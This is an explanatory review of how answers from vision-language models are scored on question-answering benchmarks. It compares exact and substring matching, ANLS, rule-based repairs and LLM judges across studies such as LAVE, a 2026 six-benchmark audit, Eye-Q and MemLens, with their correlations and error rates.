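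The explanation is plausible because a weaker system, like a harder benchmark, leaves the judge more wrong answers to accept. But the BLIP systems also differed in their training, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of accuracy.

The number of references also matters. LAVE's largest gains, 19.00 and 16.57 points (the latter with a BLIP system), came on VG-QA, which has one reference per question. With only one reference, exact match rejects more correct answers that a judge can then accept. On VQAv2, the ten human answers already cover many of the common wordings.

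Exact match also did better on yes/no questions, scoring 91.37 against 88.40 for LAVE with GPT-3.5 and 78.32 with Flan-T5. These questions leave little room for paraphrase, and 38.42% of them had both "yes" and "no" among the references, which made the judge less reliable. The judge could also accept a reply such as "tile" to the question of whether a floor was made of wood, while people marked it wrong. Adding an instruction in capital letters to accept only "yes" or "no" helped GPT-3.5 slightly but did not help the other judges. On the remaining questions, which made up 87% of the total, LAVE with GPT-3.5 scored 65.72 and exact match scored 56.64.

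### What each part of the prompt contributed

Mañas and colleagues also measured the effect of removing parts of the prompt one at a time, using Flan-T5 on a separate set of 4,000 answers. The full prompt reached a correlation of 66.74. The correlation fell to 65.40 with four worked examples instead of eight, and to 59.07 with one. Keeping the rare reference answers lowered the full prompt's correlation to 64.89.

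Removing the judge's written reason lowered the correlation with human ratings by only 1.17 points overall. On VQAv2, including the reason raised the correlation by 8.83 points for BLIP-2's answers and 6.81 for BLIP's, but on VG-QA it lowered the correlation by about 2.3 points for both systems. The LAVE paper's tentative explanation is that reasoning step by step helps when the judge has to reconcile ten conflicting references, and adds little when there is only one.

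Giving the judge a caption of the image raised the overall correlation by 0.20 points, to 66.94. The correlation rose by 1 to 2 points in three of the four settings and fell by about 3.5 in the fourth. The datasets' human annotators wrote these captions, and captions written by a model might have helped less. Mañas and colleagues left captions out because the benefit was small and would have required an extra captioning model.

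They also checked by hand whether a person could grade the answers to 100 examples from the references alone. The image was necessary in 12 cases and helpful in another 11, typically because the annotators had missed a valid answer. A text-only judge can grade those 12 correctly only by luck or by guessing from general knowledge.

Other researchers used LAVE with newer judges and different questions. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used it with Llama 3.3 70B because each question had only one reference answer. Hugging Face's blog post *LAVE* (2024) applied it to about 200 document questions. The same answers scored 0.002 under ANLS and 0.58 under LAVE with Llama 2 7B as the judge.

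An ANLS score near zero almost certainly reflects the answers' format, since the VLM had scored 84% on *DocVQA*. The 0.58 is harder to interpret. The post has no human ratings to check it against, and although its text describes several worked examples, the printed code contains only one, without a rating or a reason. Hugging Face says the post is not a comprehensive study.

### Answers that are too general

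When a model answers "dog" and the reference is "Newfoundland dog", a judge has to decide how to score the answer. It is true but less specific than the reference, and the question "What's this?" didn't indicate that a breed was required. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, addressed this by asking the model a second question.

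They turned image-classification datasets into open-ended questions. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, they cropped each image to its largest labelled object and asked what it was. An image-text model converted the response and all the class names into vectors, and the response counted as correct if the right class's vector was the closest to it. This method accepts "a mountain lion" for "cougar", which exact match would reject.

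If the response failed, the script compared it with the broader categories above the correct class, such as "dog" above "Newfoundland dog", and picked the most similar one. If the similarity was at least 0.37, it asked "What type of dog is this?" Otherwise, it asked "What type of object is this?" to avoid giving away part of the answer.

Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 8.1 to 15.4 points for the eight VLMs tested. BLIP-2 with the language model OPT went from 57.10% to 67.22%, and LLaVA went from 45.07% to 57.12%. On a dataset of human activities, the gains were 4.7 to 10.1 points.

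Part of these gains may come from the follow-up question itself, because it takes the broader category from the correct label. For example, "What type of dog is this?" reveals that "dog" was right. Some models still could not supply the detail. One answered "shoe" for a slip-on shoe, then answered the follow-up question with "black".

### Which metrics work on both short and long answers

Ging and colleagues also compared metrics with human ratings on 1,000 VQAv2 questions. They chose two VLMs with very different styles, BLIP-2 (1.6 words per answer on average) and LLaVA (12.6 words). Three people rated each answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely right) by comparing it with a single reference. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

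| Metric | Both VLMs | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 10 worked examples | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.929 |
| Llama 2 70B, 5 worked examples | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.894 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 0.798 | 0.733 | 0.865 |
| Substring match | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| Exact match | 0.525 | 0.837 | 0.000 |
| BERTScore | 0.223 | 0.357 | −0.081 |

LLaVA scored 0% on VQAv2 under exact match, because it always answered in sentences, and 55.66% under substring match. Substring match also correlated with the human ratings better than Llama 2 did as a judge without examples, and nearly as well as Llama 2 did with them. It cost almost nothing to run, while GPT-4 cost about $3.66 per 1,000 answers at 2023 prices.

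Substring matching is easy to exploit, however. Ging and colleagues tested a fake model that answered every question with the 20 most common answers in the training data, and it scored 59.91%. Partly wrong answers from real models can also benefit. When LLaVA answered "carrots and green beans" and the reference was "carrots", substring matching and Llama 2 both gave full marks, while GPT-4 gave 0.25.

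GPT-4's correlation of 0.972 isn't directly comparable with LAVE's 68.91, because the two studies asked people to do different things. Ging and colleagues' raters compared two texts and were told not to imagine the image. The study kept only questions on which at least four of the ten original annotators had agreed, or nine for yes/no questions, and automatically gave every exact match a 5. The raters' alpha was 0.93, against 0.62 for the crowd workers who judged answers from the picture in the LAVE study. The high correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 could apply a clear reference to a clear question, but not how it would handle ambiguous questions or a wrong reference.

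### Similarity and correctness

Ji, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering*, came to a much less favourable view of LLM judges. Their dataset, AVE (Assessing VQA Evaluators), contains 3,592 samples taken from the answers of five VLMs to questions from four VQA datasets. They left out every answer that matched the reference exactly, so exact match would mark all the remaining answers wrong. Three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 10, with an alpha of 0.713.

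Each sample comes in several versions that should all get about the same score. One has the original answer and reference, another turns the answer into sentences ("elephants" becomes "The animals are elephants"), and a third changes the form of the reference, for example its tense. Ji and colleagues used these to define three properties of an evaluator:

- Alignment is the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the three versions.
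- Consistency is log(1 ÷ v), where v is the average variance of the evaluator's scores across the three versions of a sample. It is high if rewording an answer barely changes its score.
- Generalization is log(1 ÷ w), where w is the variance of the alignment across the four source datasets.

Consistency and generalization mean little without alignment. An evaluator that gave every answer the same score would have zero variance and unlimited consistency. BLEU-4, a metric that counts shared word sequences, had an alignment of −1.5 but got one of the highest generalization scores, 11.25, because it did equally badly on all four datasets.

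ChatGPT's alignment was 20.3, compared with 44.2 for SBERT, a much smaller model that compares sentence vectors. Ji and colleagues' own evaluator, SFVE, reached 58.1. It also compares vectors, but they had trained it to give synonyms and reworded answers similar vectors and wrong answers dissimilar ones. When they left out the training on synonyms and antonyms in a smaller version, its alignment dropped from 56.4 to 40.4. SFVE had an advantage on this test because part of its training data came from the same four datasets, though from different questions.

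They then used SFVE to score several VLMs on another set of questions. The VLM mPLUG-Owl, which always answered in sentences, scored 0.0 under the ten-annotator rule and 69.1 under SFVE. The older LXMERT scored 37.3 and 67.9, so SFVE reversed their ranking. SFVE's numbers are average similarity scores, so 69.1 does not mean that 69.1% of the answers were correct. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with another evaluator's.

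ChatGPT's poor result is weak evidence against LLM judges, because ChatGPT was prompted to rate the similarity of two sentences, not to judge whether an answer was correct. The prompt's example gave "what a good day" and "how nice the weather is" a similarity of 0.91. Both sentences in each comparison also began with the same question, so they shared most of their words even when one answer was right and the other wrong. The prompt had no worked examples from VQA, although examples helped the judges in both of the other studies.

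The human ratings also measured similarity. The instructions told annotators not to judge whether a response was correct, and to give "blue" a 2 or 3 when the reference was "white". A count of 5 trees instead of 4 received 3 to 5 points. A judge that scored both answers 0 would correctly mark them wrong, but it would align less well with the human ratings because it would not rank them above absurd answers.

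*CUS-QA* (2025), a newer dataset of open-ended questions that depend on local knowledge, supports the more favourable view. Every metric except the LLM judge correlated substantially less with human judgments on visual questions than on textual ones. The LLM-based metrics reached correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 on both types, well below the 0.97 that GPT-4 achieved on the clear-cut questions Ging and colleagues had selected.

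## The 2026 audit of six short-answer benchmarks

Ye and colleagues estimate how many correct answers from recent VLMs six benchmarks wrongly reject. In their opening example, a VLM is asked which airline a jet in a photograph belongs to. It answers "Air France", but the scoring rule marks this wrong because the reference answer is "Airfrance". Mañas and colleagues had people rate every answer, which limited them to about 22,100 answers from older systems. Ye and colleagues instead gave an LLM judge only the answers that the official rule had rejected, and had people check a sample of its verdicts.

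### Six models, six benchmarks and two judges

Four of the VLMs, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B, are open-weight models and answered the full question sets. The closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. The models were instructed to answer with "a single word or phrase", so they had less reason to write full sentences than in ordinary use.

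Of the 41,724 questions in the six benchmarks, 26,074 come from ST-VQA and 5,000 from TextVQA, another benchmark about text in photographs. The rest come from DocVQA, InfographicVQA and two parts of ChartQA, one with human-written answers and one with machine-generated answers. ST-VQA accounts for about 70% of the open-weight models' official errors, so any figure pooled over the six benchmarks mostly describes ST-VQA. The audit probably used ST-VQA training questions, which some of the VLMs may have seen before, because its ST-VQA question count is close to the 26,308 in the training set and far above the 4,163 in the test set.

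The official rules rejected 36,357 answers from the open-weight models and 676 from the closed ones. DeepSeek-Chat, a text-only judge, received each rejected answer with its question and references, and decided whether the answer meant the same as a reference.

People then graded 570 of the rejected answers, drawn from every benchmark and model. Against their majority verdict, the judge had a precision of 97.6% (95% confidence interval 95.3% to 98.8%), a recall of 95.5% and a kappa of 0.917. These figures imply, to within an answer or so, that 336 answers were acceptable and 234 were not, and that the judge wrongly rejected 15 and wrongly accepted 8. About 59% of the sample was therefore acceptable, but the judge accepted only 31.5% of the full set of rejected answers.

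Ye and colleagues also ran a second text-only judge, moonshot-v1-8k, on all 37,033 answers. The two judges gave the same verdict on 89.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.760. Moonshot accepted 33.7%, slightly more than DeepSeek, and the judges' acceptance rates for the six benchmarks correlated at 0.999. That correlation is based on only six pairs of rates, which vary widely between benchmarks, so it is little evidence of agreement on individual answers. Of the roughly 3,900 answers on which the judges disagreed, Moonshot alone accepted about 2,350 and DeepSeek alone about 1,540, so most of the disagreements canceled out in the totals. Both judges relied on the same references without seeing the images, so they would share any mistake caused by a wrong reference.

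### How far the scores moved

The table shows each open-weight model's official accuracy followed by its accuracy after adding the answers that DeepSeek accepted.

| Benchmark | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma3 | Llama-3.2 | Mean correction | Share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 84.3 → 91.8 | 75.8 → 85.6 | 71.6 → 82.4 | 70.2 → 78.7 | +9.2 | 28.5–47.7% |
| TextVQA | 82.7 → 87.5 | 84.3 → 89.4 | 76.6 → 82.8 | 84.0 → 87.4 | +4.9 | 21.2–32.2% |
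| DocVQA | 93.3 → 94.6 | 93.8 → 96.7 | 87.4 → 89.8 | 91.9 → 94.8 | +2.4 | 18.9–46.1% |
| InfographicVQA | 72.8 → 75.2 | 80.1 → 82.0 | 57.2 → 60.9 | 68.4 → 70.7 | +2.5 | 7.2–9.2% |
| ChartQA-Human | 77.7 → 79.9 | 78.4 → 81.4 | 63.4 → 66.2 | 55.3 → 58.2 | +2.8 | 6.6–14.1% |
| ChartQA-Machine | 94.0 → 94.2 | 94.5 → 94.5 | 88.2 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 91.5 | +0.2 | 0–4.1% |

The correction to accuracy is the share of answers the official rule rejected multiplied by the share of those the judge accepted. On ST-VQA, the rule rejected 15.7% of InternVL3's answers, and the judge accepted 47.7% of those. This adds 7.5 points (15.7 × 0.477), raising accuracy from 84.3% to 91.8%.

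That figure is calculated as if every verdict of the judge were correct. The judge's precision was 97.6%, so about 7.3 of the 7.5 points come from answers that were actually acceptable. The judge also missed 4.5% of the acceptable answers, which nearly offsets the wrong ones it accepted. The corrected gain is about 7.7 points (7.3 ÷ 0.955), for an accuracy of 92.0%.

The judge's errors do not cancel out when few of the rejected answers were acceptable. In the sample, the judge accepted 8 of the 234 unacceptable answers, or 3.4%. On InfographicVQA, it accepted 7.2% of Llama-3.2's errors. If the judge's error rates were the same there, only about 4.1% of the errors would have been acceptable, and the correction would shrink from 2.3 points to 1.3. The 3.4% would be too high, and the problem smaller, if the reviewers deliberately drew extra answers that the judge had accepted. The corrections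 for InfographicVQA and ChartQA-Human are therefore less certain than those for ST-VQA and TextVQA.

GPT-5.4 gained 9.4 points on ST-VQA, with a 95% interval of 7.0 to 12.0, and 5.4 points on TextVQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.0 points on ST-VQA and 4.6 points on TextVQA. In the main results, Sonnet's official score, judged score and share of accepted errors are the same on ChartQA-Machine and DocVQA, possibly because of a duplication. Its ChartQA-Machine figures and the closed-model average for that benchmark are therefore best ignored.

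On ST-VQA, the models with the highest official scores tended to have the largest share of official errors that the judge accepted as correct. The judge accepted 20.7% of the errors of Sonnet, which had the lowest score at 61.4%, and 47.7% of InternVL3's. Each model lost roughly 7 to 11 points to wording, however well it read signs, and better models made fewer real errors. On DocVQA, GPT-5.4 had only nine official errors in 200 questions, and the judge accepted seven of them, so a developer studying those nine answers would learn more about the scoring rule than about what the model can't read.

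### Why the ST-VQA correction is so large

Part of the ST-VQA correction depends on the scoring method Ye and colleagues used, which was apparently exact match. They mention ANLS, an edit-distance metric, only for DocVQA and InfographicVQA. Biten and colleagues designed ST-VQA for ANLS, under which "Air France" scores 0.9 against "Airfrance" once both are in lower case.

*ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) reported both ANLS and exact match for the same submissions on ST-VQA. The winning system scored 50.6 under ANLS and 43.5 under exact match when it had a short list of candidate words for each image, and 28.2 against 18.1 when it had none. ANLS gives partial credit for misread letters, so correct answers that exact match rejected do not account for all of these 7- and 10-point gaps. Still, a researcher who scores ST-VQA by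 ANLS should expect a smaller undercount than 9.2 points.

Incomplete data files may have added slightly to the corrections. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues report that 17,643 rows of their saved results lacked some reference answers. They restored these in a separate score and left the official one unchanged. With the full references, the automatic score, which uses no LLM, was 4.0 points higher on codes such as room numbers and 3.3 points higher on text read from images. The missing references cannot explain most of the ST-VQA correction, because they affected only 8.4% of that benchmark's rows, and the official rule presumably scored many of those as correct anyway.

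### Numbers, text readings, codes and lists

Ye and colleagues sorted the questions by answer type, using simple rules based on the question's opening words, the form of the reference answer and each dataset's own labels. The table's last column shows how often, across the four open-weight models, DeepSeek accepted an answer that the official rule had rejected.

| Answer type | Reference | Answer in a different form | Share of questions | Errors accepted |
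|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates, yes/no | 2014 | a sentence ending "in 2014 with 52%" | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Text read from the image | SEPTRA | SEPTRA Suspension | 22.6% | 36.4% |
| Codes | C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5. | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Lists | Austria, Chile | Austria and Chile | 4.3% | 39.2% |
| Everything else | | | 42.0% | not listed |

A number has few acceptable forms, such as "4", "four" and perhaps "4 people". The text of a sign or label has many, because a model can copy more or less of it, add a descriptive word or change the spacing. A list can vary in all the ways its items can, and also in its separators and order. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, also describes the penalty from string comparison as heaviest for lists and free text. Zhang, who works at the company PageIndex, gives no measurements by answer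 type, so the paper supports this explanation but not the percentages.

The last column can be misleading because it shows a share of errors, not of all answers. Lists of two items had 40.0% of their errors accepted, compared with 31.9% for lists of three or more. Longer lists leave more room for both wording differences and real errors, and each real error lowers the percentage.

The answer types also explain less than the paper's main text suggests. Ye and colleagues argue there that the instability follows the type of answer rather than the benchmark alone. In an appendix, they report that the benchmark accounts for 5.0% of the variation in the judge's verdicts on rejected answers, a plain split into numbers and text for 3.3%, and the answer types for 2.4%. ChartQA-Machine shows why the benchmark matters. Of its questions, 86.4% have a number, date or yes/no answer, yet the judge accepted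 at most 4.1% of any open-weight model's errors, compared with 21.1% for this answer type across all six benchmarks. ChartQA's rule allows a numeric tolerance, unlike exact match.

In addition, 42% of all questions fall outside the classification's four named types. This share is highest for ST-VQA, at nearly half, and ST-VQA also has the largest correction.

### Rankings and harmless prompt changes

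The corrections rarely changed the order of the four open-weight models. InternVL3 overtook Llama-3.2 on TextVQA, and the reverse happened on DocVQA. After correction, the two models are only 0.1 points apart on TextVQA (about 5 answers) and 0.2 points on DocVQA (about 11 answers). Both gaps are well within the judge's margin of error, so the models are effectively tied.

The gaps between models changed more. Gemma3's lead over Llama-3.2 on ST-VQA grew from 1.4 points to 3.7, because the official rule had rejected more of Gemma3's correct answers. Ye and colleagues warn that the average correction on ST-VQA, TextVQA and DocVQA exceeds the smallest gap between neighbouring models. However, corrections change the gaps only if they differ between models, and on ST-VQA they range from 7.5 to 10.8 points.

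Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Ye and colleagues tried seven prompt variants that should not matter, such as replacing "Give a short exact answer only" with "Give only the precise short answer". They counted flips, which are questions whose official result changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The average flip rate ranged from 1.8% for InternVL3 on ChartQA-Machine to 29.4% for Gemma3 on InfographicVQA.

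On some benchmarks, flips went more in one direction than the other, which makes them more of a concern. Gemma3 had a flip rate of 20.4% on DocVQA and its score fell by 16.8 points on average, so 18.6% of its answers went from right to wrong and only 1.8% went from wrong to right. On ST-VQA, 4.4% of its answers went from right to wrong and 2.0% went from wrong to right.

Qwen2.5-VL was the extreme case. Its TextVQA accuracy was 89.2% with the prompt "Give only the final short answer" and 25.8% with "Provide a brief, exact answer". The appendix attributes the drop to long-winded responses.

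It's harder to tell how many flips changed only the wording of an answer and how many changed its substance. Ye and colleagues report that rewording the instruction lowered the official score by 6.7 points on average but the score with restored references by only 2.8. Changing only the text around the question lowered the official score by 4.7 points and raised the restored one by 0.5. They take the second result as a sign that the answers stayed about as good and only their form changed. But both scores come from comparing strings, and the audit has no judged scores for the reworded prompts. In their limitations section, they therefore claim only that the scores are unstable.

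### Repairing the match without an LLM

A better rule is enough to fix some false rejects. Ye and colleagues wrote a script that trims responses, for example from "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006", and rewrites the reference answers into other acceptable forms. Running it on the open-weight models' 166,731 answers took about 45 seconds on an 80-core machine.

Trimming the responses raised accuracy by 0.26 points but made 31 correct answers wrong. Expanding the references raised it by 1.06 points without making any correct answers wrong. Doing both raised it by 1.34 points, made 4 correct answers wrong, and recovered 17.44% of the answers that the judge had accepted. Extra words around the answer were evidently a small part of the problem, as expected when models are told to answer in a word or phrase. Most of the remaining 82.56% require recognizing paraphrases or alternative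 names, which string rules don't do.

The repair closed very different shares of the gap on different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Mean correction by the judge | Gain from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | +9.2 | +1.71 |
| TextVQA | +4.9 | +0.75 |
| DocVQA | +2.4 | +0.52 |
| InfographicVQA | +2.5 | +0.75 |
| ChartQA-Human | +2.8 | +2.14 |
| ChartQA-Machine | +0.2 | +0.10 |

On ChartQA-Human, whose answers are mostly numbers, the rules raised measured accuracy about three quarters as much as the judge did. *ChartM³* (2025), which builds training data for chart questions, found something similar when it scored the same ChartQA answers with the original relaxed accuracy, with a version that strips units and standardises numbers ("116,000" becomes "116000"), and with the LLM Qwen-Max as a judge.

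| Model | Original rule | Cleaned-up rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.16 | 83.64 | 83.92 |
| The same, trained on 142,000 worked solutions | 78.16 | 84.56 | 84.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 80.72 | 81.08 | 80.44 |
| The same, trained on 142,000 worked solutions | 72.04 | 82.00 | 82.32 |

Under the original rule, the training appears to have made both models worse, by 5.00 and 8.68 points. Under the cleaned-up rule and the LLM judge, it made them slightly better. Those two methods differ by at most 0.64 points, so for these answers a few lines of code gave nearly the same totals as an LLM.

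The repair can also accept wrong answers, but the count of breaks misses this error because it includes only correct answers that become wrong. A wrong answer that starts to pass is counted as a gain. The 17.44% corresponds to about 2,000 answers, yet the script recovered about 2,240, so the judge had rejected roughly 240 of the answers that the repair accepted. Some of these may be mistakes by the judge, but others are probably new false accepts.

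Zhang describes how easily adding acceptable answers to a reference can introduce a wrong one. One question asked for another two companies in a set of slides, and the stored answer was that it could not be answered. Two rounds of review treated "none" as an equally good answer. A script that counted the matching contacts then found one, so "none" was wrong. Without that check, the benchmark would have kept accepting a wrong answer unnoticed.

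Benchmark designers can also choose questions that suit a string-matching rule. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) uses questions whose exact answers appear in the documents and tells models which formats to use for units and dates. Its script requires numbers, units and dates to match exactly and accepts other text if its ANLS similarity is above 0.9. The scores are reproducible without a judge, but this rule would also fail to match "Air France" with "Airfrance", because their similarity is exactly 0.9.

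### What judging only the rejected answers leaves out

Ye and colleagues sent the judge only answers that the official rule had rejected. Like hybrid scoring, this design can raise a score but not lower it. It estimates the rule's false rejects (correct answers marked wrong) but not its false accepts (wrong answers marked correct). A judged score of 91.8% is therefore the true accuracy only if the rule accepted no wrong answers and the judge made no net error.

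The omission is probably minor for exact match, because string matching seldom scored an answer too high in the LAVE study, where people also rated the accepted answers. It may matter more for looser rules.

ChartQA's 5% tolerance lets wrong years pass, as the chart benchmark *EvoChart* (2024) and *ChartM³* also point out. The 0.2-point correction on ChartQA-Machine therefore shows only that the rule rejects few correct answers, and an official score of 94% could well be too high.

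Something similar may apply to DocVQA and InfographicVQA. ANLS normally gives partial credit, but the audit's corrections add up only if each answer counted as either right or wrong, so Ye and colleagues must have used a cut-off. If it was the usual 0.5, a date or an amount with one wrong digit would often have passed and never have reached the judge.

*Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) gives some evidence that ANLS can make a model look better than it is. In its early experiments, ANLS always rose during training, even when accuracy fell. If ANLS only undercounted by a steady amount, it would have fallen along with accuracy. The researchers switched to an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 405B, because its judgments were closer to their own.

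Judging every answer, or at least a random sample of the accepted ones, would have closed this gap. This would have required a moderate amount of extra judging, since the official rules accepted about 130,000 of the open-weight models' answers. Human audits that covered accepted answers have found wrong answers marked correct. In *VisualNeedle*, nearly all the automatic grading's mistakes were false accepts of this kind.

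### Eye-Q, where exact match was not the problem

An exact-match score can be low without greatly undercounting correct answers. *EYE-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,343 picture puzzles that each encode a word or phrase. For example, a cup of tea on a chair stands for "teacher". Of the puzzles, 300 are in English, 671 are in Persian, 50 are in Arabic and 322 need both English and Persian. The scoring script compares each answer with the one intended solution after minimal clean-up.

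Scores were low even though the standard prompt gave the length of the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six VLMs on that prompt, solved 42.76% of the English puzzles and 14.89% of the Arabic ones. To check whether exact match caused the low scores, Najar and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar each wrong answer was to the solution. In all four language groups, most wrong answers had low similarity to the solution, so they were not paraphrases of it.

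The main version of this test uses the last answer from a procedure that tells the model its previous answer was incorrect and asks it to try again. This is a flaw, because a model that began with a near miss would have moved away from it before the measurement. But the pattern is the same in an appendix analysis of the standard prompt, where the model answers only once.

Extra attempts and letter hints raised accuracy only modestly. Averaged over the six models and four language groups, accuracy was 11.53% with the standard prompt, 15.63% with up to two further attempts, and 18.11% when the prompt revealed a quarter of the answer's letters. The letters should have helped much more if the models had usually found the right idea and missed only the exact word.

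These questions ask for a specific word, unlike those in ST-VQA, where "Air France" and "Airfrance" name the same airline. The solution to a puzzle built from tea and a chair is "teacher", and "instructor" is wrong even though it means the same thing. A judge told to accept synonyms would therefore make the score less accurate here.

Najar and colleagues show the similarities as curves and don't count how many of the answers marked wrong people would accept. Even a small share could matter because the models make so many errors. If one in twenty of Gemini 2.5 Pro's English errors were an acceptable variant, its accuracy would rise by 2.9 points, more than the average correction on DocVQA, but would still be below 46%.

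## Judges that accept wrong answers: MemLens and VisualNeedle

An LLM judge can also raise a score by accepting wrong answers. MemLens and VisualNeedle, two benchmarks from May 2026, compared samples of their judges' verdicts with human grades. Both judges agreed with people on more than 93% of answers, but nearly all of their errors were wrong answers marked correct, so the measured accuracies were several points too high.

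### Why MemLens does not rely on substring matching

MemLens tests whether a system remembers what a user said and showed it over many conversations. Each of its 789 questions comes with a chat history of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes images. Some questions ask for a detail from one conversation, and others require combining facts from several, working out dates and durations, or tracking a preference that changes. The rest lack the needed evidence, and the right response is to decline to answer. MemLens evaluates 27 VLMs and seven memory agents, which store the history and look up parts of it to answer each question.

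The reference answers are short but take many forms, including counts, dollar amounts, dates, ordered lists, option letters and refusals. The evaluation prompt asks for the answer alone, but many VLMs add several sentences of justification or a long reasoning trace, which may contain the reference by chance. In a worked example from the judge's prompt, the response to a yes/no question switches sides several times and ends on "maybe yes but text doesnt say". Substring matching would accept this response whichever answer was the reference, because it contains both "yes" and "no".

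The judge is Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, an open VLM from Alibaba that is also one of the 27 tested models. It reads the question, the reference and the response, and returns 0 or 1. It is prompted to grade only the last clearly stated answer, and to give 0 to responses that contradict themselves or never reach a conclusion. Repetition alone does not lower the score. In another worked example, a response that keeps rechecking itself but says "no" every time gets a 1. A script keeps only the last 6,000 characters of longer outputs and gives 0 to any response over 500 words.

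### Agreement with a second judge and with people

The developers had GPT-5.4-mini regrade 800 of the 73,784 responses. The two judges agreed on 96.40% of them, with a kappa of 0.93, and ranked the models almost identically (a Spearman correlation of 0.97). The 800 include 200 responses that the script had already set to 0 and 15 empty ones, where agreement is easy. Based on the published rates by question type, Qwen accepted about 255 of the other 585 responses and GPT-5.4-mini about 238, a difference of 2.9 points. The gap was widest on questions about a detail from one conversation, where Qwen accepted 45.6% and GPT-5.4-mini 39.1%.

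Two LLMs may make the same mistakes, so comparing the judge with people is more informative. Three annotators labelled 484 responses and discussed disagreements until they agreed on a verdict. The judge matched that verdict on 93.60% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.86. It wrongly accepted 29 responses and wrongly rejected 2, so measured accuracy on this sample was 5.6 points higher with the judge's verdicts than with the annotators'.

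The developers do not report how many of the 484 responses people accepted, but the kappa and the error counts imply about a third. The same arithmetic also allows about 62%, which is unlikely on a benchmark where no system scored above 59%. If a third is right, the judge accepted about 184 responses, 29 of them wrong, for a precision of about 84%.

The 29 false accepts fall into a few patterns:

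| Question type | False accepts | What the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Detail from one conversation | 11 | short answers that matched only part of the reference |
| Declining to answer | 10 | hedged answers counted as refusals |
| Changing preferences | 5 | wordy answers that differed from the literal reference |
| Several conversations, dates and durations | 3 | borderline cases |

The effect on the published scores is probably smaller than 5.6 points. Nine of the ten refusals wrongly accepted as correct came from runs that the developers later replaced, and without them the surplus falls to about 4 points. The developers also chose part of the sample to cover difficult cases, so it doesn't represent the whole benchmark.

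### Rescoring 12,234 answers by fixed rules

For a larger check, the developers rescored every response from all 34 systems at the shortest history length wherever the reference answer had a fixed form. Their rules compare whole numbers, strip currency symbols, convert dates to one format, and check for refusal phrases from a set list. In the table, all figures except the number of responses are percentages.

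| Question | Responses | Accuracy by judge | Accuracy by rules | Judge accepts, rule rejects | Judge rejects, rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting across conversations | 1,551 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Adding up amounts | 1,440 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Yes or no | 1,082 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Putting events in order | 661 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Choosing the longer duration | 2,632 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
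| Giving a date | 2,285 | 53.0 | 47.3 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Declining to answer | 2,583 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| All | 12,234 | 42.3 | 37.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

If the rules are right, the judge inflated accuracy by 4.4 points (5.4 points of false accepts minus 1.0 of false rejects), which matches the gap between 42.3% and 37.8% apart from rounding. The developers put the inflation at about 5%, which is closer to the false accepts alone. About one in eight of the answers that the judge accepted failed the rule (5.4 ÷ 42.3). On questions about the order of events, nearly half of the accepted answers failed, because the judge gave full marks to sequences that were almost right.

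The rescoring also changed the ranking. The top five systems stayed in the top five, but three others dropped out of the top ten: GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking (a version of the judge model that reasons before it answers) and the memory agent Mem0 with GPT-4.1-mini as its language model. All three write wordy justifications, which the judge accepted and the rules rejected. The judge can pick an answer out of a paragraph, and it doesn't penalize extra sentences as long as the final answer seems to fit. But the more a response contains, the easier it is for the judge to find something that resembles the reference.

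The developers conclude that the judge's leniency does not reorder the top of the leaderboard. This holds for which systems make up the top five, but across all 34 systems the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.78, well below the 0.97 between the two LLM judges. Two judges that are lenient in similar ways will agree on a ranking even if a stricter method would change it.

### Whether the fixed rules are right

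The 4.4-point figure is accurate only if the rules are, and rule-based checkers also make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the automatic checkers used in training language models, finds that rule-based checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics their precision is at least 0.99, but their average recall is 0.86 to 0.93. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *TinyV* (2025), which also studied maths answers, found that the most common cause of these wrongful rejections was a difference in language, particularly where the reference or the response contained ordinary words.

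MemLens responses contain many ordinary words, so some of the judge's apparent false accepts are probably correct answers that the rules failed to match. For example, the questions about durations have "A" or "B" as the reference answer. If the reference is "A", the response "Duration 1 is longer" is correct, but a rule that checks for the letter would reject it.

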